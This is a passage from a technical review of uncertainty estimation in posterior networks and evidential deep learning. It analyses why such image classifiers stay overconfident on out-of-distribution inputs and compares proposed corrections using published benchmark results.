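Increasing the evidence from 10,000 to 100,000 units lowers the loss by only 0.0006, a reduction that training could easily fail to achieve. Still, the loss keeps falling as evidence increases far beyond the 890 units that give a confidence of 0.99.

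PostNet multiplies the density by the number of training examples to get its evidence. Training can adjust the density to offset this multiplier, as it apparently did for NatPN's certainty budgets, so the evidence need not grow with the amount of data. With ten times as many examples, a density one tenth as high gives the same 100,000 units of evidence. This would explain why Shen and colleagues found nearly constant uncertainty.

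The loss has no term for OOD inputs, and its entropy term favours less evidence only on training inputs. On other inputs, the only limit on evidence is that each density must integrate to one.

### Whether normalization supplies what the loss lacks

A defender of PostNet can accept the theorem and still reject the criticism, because the theorem assumes that a model can choose the evidence for each input independently. PostNet has a fixed certainty budget, so raising the evidence on familiar inputs leaves less for the rest of the latent space.

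An experiment by Shen and colleagues on three clusters in the plane supports this defence. They compared PostNet and NatPN with Belief Matching, a method with an equivalent loss whose concentrations are free network outputs. Only the density-based models could distinguish the area around the clusters from the empty regions. Shen and colleagues then replaced the loss with a squared error that pulls the log concentrations towards nearly the same target. This made little difference, so the density mattered more than the exact form of the loss.

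The advantage disappeared on real images, where PostNet and NatPN were not clearly better than Belief Matching at detecting OOD images. The models were trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, with four OOD sets for each. Shen and colleagues suggest that density models may work poorly even in a moderate number of dimensions. Their latent spaces for PostNet had 6 dimensions on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100. However, they measured only AUROC and AUPR, so they could have missed a difference in confidence on OOD images.

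Even so, normalization does not limit the evidence at the points where OOD inputs land. Suppose the flows put 99% of their density on the training digits and reach the target of 100,000 units there. With 60,000 digits, the regions containing them have a total volume of about 0.6. The remaining 1% of the density amounts to 600 units of evidence. Spread at 100 units per unit of volume, it would cover a volume of 6, ten times that of the digits. An OOD input anywhere in that volume could have a confidence of up to 0.92.

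The loss barely penalizes this leftover density. Moving it onto the digits would raise their evidence by 1%, which no longer lowers the loss once the evidence has reached its target. Even if the digits had only 10,000 units of evidence each, the loss would fall by less than 0.00001. Normalization empties the rest of the space only as long as more density on the training examples noticeably lowers the loss. Real flows may leave less density behind than this example assumes, but neither the loss nor normalization guarantees it.

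### Why the ranking can still be good

With a target of 100,000 units, OOD inputs can have far less evidence, and so rank correctly, while keeping a high confidence. An OOD input with a hundredth of the target evidence would still have a confidence of 0.99. Its confidence would fall to 0.20 only if its evidence were 80,000 times lower than the target.

Whether a high target actually raises confidence on OOD inputs depends on the encoder. Take again a Gaussian class of 6,000 examples in six dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an OOD input 3.5 standard deviations from the centre. The evidence is about 1,550 units at the centre and 3.4 at the OOD input, whose confidence is 0.33. Training can raise the evidence at the centre to about 99,000 by halving the cluster's width, with two possible results for the OOD input:

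- If the encoder also halves the OOD input's distance from the centre, the input stays 3.5 standard deviations away. Its rank does not change, but its evidence rises to 217 and its confidence to 0.96.
- If the OOD input stays where it was, it is now seven standard deviations away. Its evidence is practically zero, its confidence is 0.10, and its rank improves.

The loss depends only on the training examples, so it is equally low in both cases. Minimizing it can therefore produce good ranking with high confidence, but does not have to. The result depends on how the encoder handles unfamiliar inputs, including how much feature collapse occurs.

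Existing experiments do not show which case is more common. When Shen and colleagues varied λ between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹ on CIFAR-10, smaller values gave better OOD detection. This fits the second case, in which clusters tighten and OOD inputs do not move with them. But a higher average AUROC does not show whether confidence on the OOD images rose or fell. Training PostNet with several entropy weights and measuring the OOD Brier score for each would test this directly.

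Results for other models also suggest that the loss is not the whole explanation. The theorem covers only inputs from the training distribution, although Carlotti and colleagues write that the fixed evidence makes evidential deep learning systematically overconfident on OOD inputs. In their benchmark, that method had the lowest OOD Brier scores of any model trained on CIFAR-10, but it was also the least accurate. DIP-EDL's loss does not set its total evidence, yet the model is overconfident on CIFAR-100 images, so a model can combine good ranking with high confidence without this flaw in the loss.

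## Methods meant to correct the confidence

Researchers have tried to lower confidence on OOD inputs by changing a model's evidence, its architecture and loss, the way a system uses its outputs, or its training data. Most reported only ranking, which can improve while the confidence stays too high.

### Choosing the multiplier on held-out data

The easiest correction is to multiply a trained model's evidence by a constant. This requires no retraining and changes neither the predicted classes nor the ranking by α₀. But usually the only data available for choosing the constant are held-out in-distribution examples.

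Tuning the evidence scaling constant on in-distribution (ID) examples tends to select values that are too large. When Carlotti and colleagues rescaled the evidence of DIP-EDL, the ID Brier score was best at the largest constant, and removing the density improved it further. Minimizing the ID Brier score would therefore lead a designer to discard the density, which is the component that lowers confidence on unfamiliar images.

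Two models can also perform almost the same on ID data but differently on OOD data. R-EDL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.6% in both versions of the benchmark, and its ID Brier scores were 0.172 and 0.174. Its OOD Brier score on house numbers, however, rose from 0.074 in the first version to 0.326 in the second.

A designer could still use ID data to find the smallest acceptable constant. Suppose 95% of ID images must keep at least 90 units of evidence, which allows a confidence of 0.91 with ten classes. If DIP-EDL's log-densities follow a Gaussian, 5% of CIFAR-10 images lie more than 1.64 standard deviations below the average, where the evidence is about 7,700 units. The designer can then divide all evidence by 86. A typical image keeps 466 units and a confidence of up to 0.98, and confidence falls to 0.20 at 5.9 standard deviations below the average instead of 10.4. This would be a real improvement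 with a modest loss of confidence on ID images, but Carlotti and colleagues tested no constant in this range. OOD images also may not lie that far below the average.

Held-out OOD examples would help the designer choose the constant if the designer checks the model's confidence on them. AUROC cannot guide the choice, because it is the same for every constant. The best constant also depends on which OOD examples the designer has. At half its normal evidence, DIP-EDL has an OOD Brier score of 0.10 on house numbers but 0.29 on CIFAR-100 images. A constant chosen with house numbers would leave the model far too confident on CIFAR-100.

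### Learned gates

GEM-FI, by Mohammed and colleagues, builds on DAEDL and tries to learn during training how much support each input has. A small network converts the features into a single number, the energy, which should be high for unfamiliar inputs. A second network uses the energy and the features to produce a gate between 0.1 and 0.9 for each class. The model multiplies each class probability by its gate and rescales the results to sum to one. It also replaces DAEDL's single output layer with three, called heads, and averages their predictions with learned weights. A penalty based on how sensitive each head's prediction is to its scores discourages the model from relying on unstable heads.

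The simpler variant GEM-CORE has the gate but only one head. These are the results for models trained on CIFAR-10, with AUROC computed from an epistemic uncertainty score:

| Model | Accuracy | ID Brier score | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN | Training time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAEDL | 0.911 | 0.143 | 0.861 | 0.893 | 28 s |
| GEM-CORE | 0.933 | 0.013 | 0.836 | 0.944 | 30 s |
| GEM-FI | 0.938 | 0.068 | 0.891 | 0.951 | 42 s |

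GEM-FI improves on DAEDL in accuracy and ranking, but takes about 50% longer to train and 20% longer per prediction. The paper's Brier scores should be read with caution, because the 0.013 reported for GEM-CORE is impossible under the paper's definition. A wrong prediction has a Brier score of at least 0.5, and GEM-CORE misclassifies about 6.7% of images, so its average must be at least 0.033. One table caption mentions averaging over the classes, which would divide the score by ten and might explain the figure.

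The formulas also give reason to doubt that the gate corrects OOD confidence. If all ten gates are equal, they cancel when the model rescales the probabilities. If they differ as much as possible, they change the odds of the top class by a factor of nine, so a top probability of 0.99 can fall to 0.92, and one of 0.999 only to 0.991. The gate can also raise confidence, for example by changing a uniform prediction into one with a top probability of 0.5.

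GEM-FI multiplies every concentration by a separate density factor, but this factor also nearly cancels in the class probabilities, because the model adds only 10⁻⁸ to each concentration instead of a prior count of one. A thousandfold drop in density can therefore lower α₀ a thousandfold, and so improve the ranking, while leaving the class probabilities almost unchanged. If the top class has a concentration of 1,000, the density factor must fall to about 10⁻¹¹ before the prediction approaches uniform. Densities over hundreds of features can vary that much, but the paper does not report how often the factor falls that low.

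Other parts of GEM-FI act on confidence more directly. One term in the loss rewards high entropy on OOD samples, and the model generates synthetic outliers in feature space during training. Averaging the heads also lowers confidence where they disagree. They disagreed on the class of 9% of CIFAR-10 images, 31% of CIFAR-100 images and 47% of house numbers. Averaging would therefore do little for the roughly half of house numbers on which the heads agreed.

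Mohammed and colleagues plotted confidence on OOD images against distance from the training features and describe the GEM models as less confident at large distances. They published no average confidence or OOD Brier score. They also fitted a temperature of 0.95 to GEM-FI on held-out CIFAR-10 images. A temperature below one makes every prediction more confident, so this ID calibration also slightly raises confidence on OOD images.

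A gate may also have little effect in practice. Song and colleagues tested a gate of a different design in an evidential ultrasound classifier and found that it barely affected the trained model. On one of their image datasets, evidential training gave better-calibrated in-distribution probabilities than ordinary training, but the advantage disappeared when they applied temperature scaling to both models.

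### Penalizing and capping the evidence

*Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, by Tang and colleagues, attributes overconfidence to evidence that grows too large. Tang and colleagues derive a loss that penalizes evidence for all classes, not only the wrong ones, and they add a limit on how much evidence the network can produce. Their model, VI-EDL, learns a direction r_c in feature space for each class and computes

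e_c = softplus(γ · (cos(z, r_c) − m))

where cos(z, r_c) measures how closely the feature vector z points in that direction. The softplus function is close to zero for very negative arguments and close to the argument itself for large positive ones. The scale γ and the margin m are learned. No cosine exceeds 1, so the evidence for a class cannot exceed softplus(γ · (1 − m)).

The cosine ignores the length of the feature vector. This prevents unusually large features from inflating the evidence, which Tang and colleagues suspect happens with medical images. But VI-EDL lacks NatPN's guarantee far from the data. If an input to a ReLU network is scaled up indefinitely, its features approach a fixed direction, so the evidence approaches a constant that may be high.

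Tang and colleagues trained VI-EDL and several other methods on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.829 | 0.727 | 0.838 | 0.809 |
| NatPN | 0.865 | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.851 |
| Re-EDL | 0.901 | 0.874 | 0.909 | 0.865 |
| VI-EDL | 0.923 | 0.876 | 0.936 | 0.879 |

VI-EDL ranks best on all three sets, though its lead over Re-EDL on CIFAR-100 is tiny. An accuracy of 83% is low for a softmax ResNet-18, which suggests the baselines were undertrained. In a second test, VI-EDL separated microscope images of blood cells from three other kinds of medical image with AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.77, compared with 0.63 to 0.68 for NatPN. Both the cap and the penalty helped on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 67% with neither, 80% with the cap alone and 74% with the penalty alone.

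Accuracy does not reveal whether the penalty makes the model too uncertain on ID inputs. For ten classes, with all the evidence on the correct one, the loss has its minimum at these values:

| Weight of the penalty | Evidence with the lowest loss | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 40 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | about 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | about 0.4 | 0.13 |

The paper gives a weight of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, although elsewhere it lists candidates between 0.01 and 0.1. With a weight of 0.5, a network that minimized the loss perfectly would predict nearly uniform class probabilities on its own training images. It could still be accurate, because accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability. Tang and colleagues report no ID Brier score or calibration error that would show how close the trained model's predictions came to uniform.

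The VI-EDL paper's closest measurement of OOD confidence compares ordinary driving scenes with scenes altered by artificial rain or fog. VI-EDL's average uncertainty, the number of classes divided by α₀, was 0.41 on the ordinary scenes and 0.58 on the altered ones. In a ten-class problem, these values would limit the average top probability to 0.63 and 0.48. Confidence falls on the altered scenes, but it is already low on the ordinary ones, and rain does not change the correct label, so the test does not cover new classes. VI-EDL may avoid high confidence on new classes too, but perhaps only by losing much of its confidence on familiar ones.

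### DAEDL and DIP-EDL as corrections

DAEDL and DIP-EDL are the only density-based corrections with published OOD Brier scores. On digits, both nearly eliminate overconfidence on OOD inputs, with little or no loss of accuracy. Neither does so on CIFAR-10, where DAEDL stays confident on both OOD sets. DIP-EDL, which uses a newer classifier, corrects much of the error on house numbers but remains confident about many CIFAR-100 images. On spectra of stars, which belonged to neither of its two classes, DIP-EDL scored 0.25 out of a possible 0.5, which means its average top probability was at least 0.75.

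### Keeping density as a separate score

Another approach, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (Mukhoti et al.), leaves the class probabilities unchanged. It trains an ordinary classifier and then fits one Gaussian per class to its features. It uses the density under these Gaussians to measure how unfamiliar an input is, and the entropy of the softmax output to measure how ambiguous it is.

A system can use a posterior network in the same way, rejecting inputs with a low α₀ and using the learned class probabilities for the rest. Separating rejection from classification does not worsen the class probabilities on accepted ID inputs. With DIP-EDL, it would improve the ID Brier score, because the unmodified classifier does better there. But the method does not lower confidence on OOD inputs, so it relies on the system rejecting them before anyone uses their class probabilities. This requires good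 ranking, which Deep Deterministic Uncertainty did not achieve when Postels and colleagues tested it on house numbers.

### When rejection makes the error harmless

Suppose a machine reads handwritten digits on parcels and sends doubtful ones to a clerk. Its posterior network assigns more than 5,000 units of evidence to 95% of ordinary digits, so the operator has the machine send the clerk any digit with less than that. Occasionally a sticker covers a digit. The network assigns such an image 100 units of evidence, all for the digit 7, and so gives 7 a probability of 101/110, or 0.92.

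This probability is far too high, but it does no harm. Among 1,000 ordinary digits and 20 covered ones, the machine sends 50 ordinary digits and all 20 covered ones to the clerk. It would send the same digits if the network gave the covered ones a uniform prediction. Multiplying all the evidence and the threshold by the same constant wouldn't change which digits it sends either.

### When it does not

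In December the clerk has time for only 1% of the ordinary digits. The operator lowers the threshold to 50 units, and the covered digits now pass. The network and its ranking do not change.

For digits that pass, the machine combines the network's probabilities with a list of expected deliveries. One covered digit is really a 1, and according to the list a 1 is twenty times as likely as a 7. The network assigns 101 units of concentration to the 7 and one to the 1, so its odds are 101 to 1 in favour of the 7. Multiplying the odds gives 101 to 20, still in favour of the 7, so the machine chooses the 7. If the network's prediction had been uniform, the machine would have chosen the 1 based on the list and sent the parcel to the right address.

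Dividing all the evidence by 100 would correct this decision. The covered digit would have one unit of evidence for the 7, so the network's odds would be only 2 to 1, and the list would outweigh them by a factor of ten. If the operator also divided the threshold by 100, the same digits would go to the clerk. The drawback is that the network would become less confident about ordinary digits with little evidence. For a digit with 5,000 units, confidence would fall from 0.998 to 0.85.

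An unchanged threshold can also fail on other images from the same dataset. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz split the ImageNet validation set into two halves and used one to set a threshold that rejected the most uncertain 5% of images. With a score based on the distance to the nearest class in feature space, the error rate, which counts rejected ID images as errors, was 24.9% on that half and 34.1% on the other. The score may have fitted the first half too closely.

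### A calibrated "don't know"

In Unified Uncertainty Calibration, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz convert epistemic uncertainty into a score for a "none of these" or "don't know" class. The softmax includes this class with the original ones, so a probability replaces the hard threshold.

Take ten classes, and suppose that the top score is 7 and the other nine are 0. The result depends on the score for "don't know":

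| Score for "don't know" | Probability of the top class | Probability of "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A later step in a system can use these probabilities directly. In the parcel example, the machine would rely on the delivery list when the probability of "don't know" was high, even if the network gave 7 a higher probability than any other digit.

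The method learns the conversion from relabelled ID images, so it needs no OOD data, but it also has the weakness of calibrating on ID data alone. The relabelled images are unusual ImageNet photographs, and real OOD images may have different combinations of uncertainty and class scores.

They tested the method on ImageNet classifiers with four uncertainty measures, none of them from a posterior network, and compared it with the hard threshold. They measured OOD confidence by counting "don't know" as the correct answer. On iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs from classes not in ImageNet, the calibration error fell by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points. On NINCO, the method still gave an ordinary label to 30% to 75% of the images, depending on the uncertainty measure. This was at most about five percentage points less than with the hard threshold.

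On new in-distribution images from ImageNet, the error rate rose or fell by at most half a percentage point, and the calibration error fell slightly. On corrupted images and artistic renditions, which keep their labels, the results sometimes got worse. With one measure of uncertainty, the calibration error on renditions rose by 2.9 points.

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz point out that an input with high uncertainty can still get an ordinary label if its top class score exceeds the score for "don't know". Far from the data, the class scores of a ReLU network can grow in proportion to distance, so the score for "don't know" has to grow faster. A Gaussian log-density could provide this, because it falls with the square of the distance. But the learned conversion would have to preserve that growth well beyond the range of the ID images used to fit it.

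### Training with unfamiliar examples

Training on OOD examples gives a model information that ID labels lack. Prior networks use a flat target for these examples. Using the same target in a posterior network would lower the density where the examples land in latent space, and could also train the encoder to move them away from the training classes.

Kim, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combined a posterior network with outlier data to find unexpected objects in road scenes. They pasted objects from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, into street images from the Cityscapes dataset. For each pixel, a flow-based network learned to predict a Beta distribution (a Dirichlet distribution with two classes) over the probability that the pixel was familiar.

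They added this network to an existing method, Residual Pattern Learning (RPL), which already trains on pasted objects. The table gives the AUPR and the share of familiar pixels wrongly flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar ones:

| Test set | AUPR, RPL | AUPR, with posterior network | Wrongly flagged, RPL | Wrongly flagged, with posterior network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | 0.925 | 0.938 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
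| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 0.706 | 0.713 | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| RoadAnomaly | 0.716 | 0.755 | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| SMIYC Obstacle | 0.969 | 0.963 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The posterior network helps on some datasets and slightly hurts on others, and it is unclear which part of the loss is responsible. As printed, the term meant to raise the variance on pasted pixels is zero for every pixel, because it takes the larger of zero and a number that is never positive. The effect may instead come from a separate term that matches the variance to the positions of the pasted objects.

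Kim and colleagues measured only ranking. They did not report how confidently the model labelled an unfamiliar object as a car or a road, or whether accuracy on familiar objects changed. They froze the original segmentation network, which probably limits any loss of performance on familiar objects. Their results show that a posterior network can use outlier data, but not that this data corrects the class probabilities.

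Charpentier and colleagues objected to prior networks because no finite set of OOD examples can represent all unfamiliar inputs, and the road-scene results fit that objection. The combined method wrongly flags 1% of familiar pixels on Fishyscapes Static, where the unexpected objects are also digitally inserted into street scenes, and 18% on RoadAnomaly, which consists of real photographs. The roads in RoadAnomaly also look less like those in the training images, which may contribute to the difference.

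Synthetic outliers don't have to be collected, but they have a similar limit. GEM-FI generates its outliers from Gaussians fitted to the classifier's features, so they can differ from the training data only in ways that those features represent. They also had little effect on ranking, since removing them lowered GEM-FI's AUPR on house numbers from 0.926 to 0.918.

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz extend the objection to all uncertainty estimation. Two inputs can differ in more ways than any representation can capture, so every model will miss some differences, and no uncertainty estimate can work without strong assumptions about which differences matter. Outlier examples are one way to state such assumptions. They can correct confidence on inputs like the examples, which may be enough for a system whose designers know what it is likely to encounter. Designers would have to measure class probabilities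 on kinds of OOD input left out of training to find out how far the correction extends.
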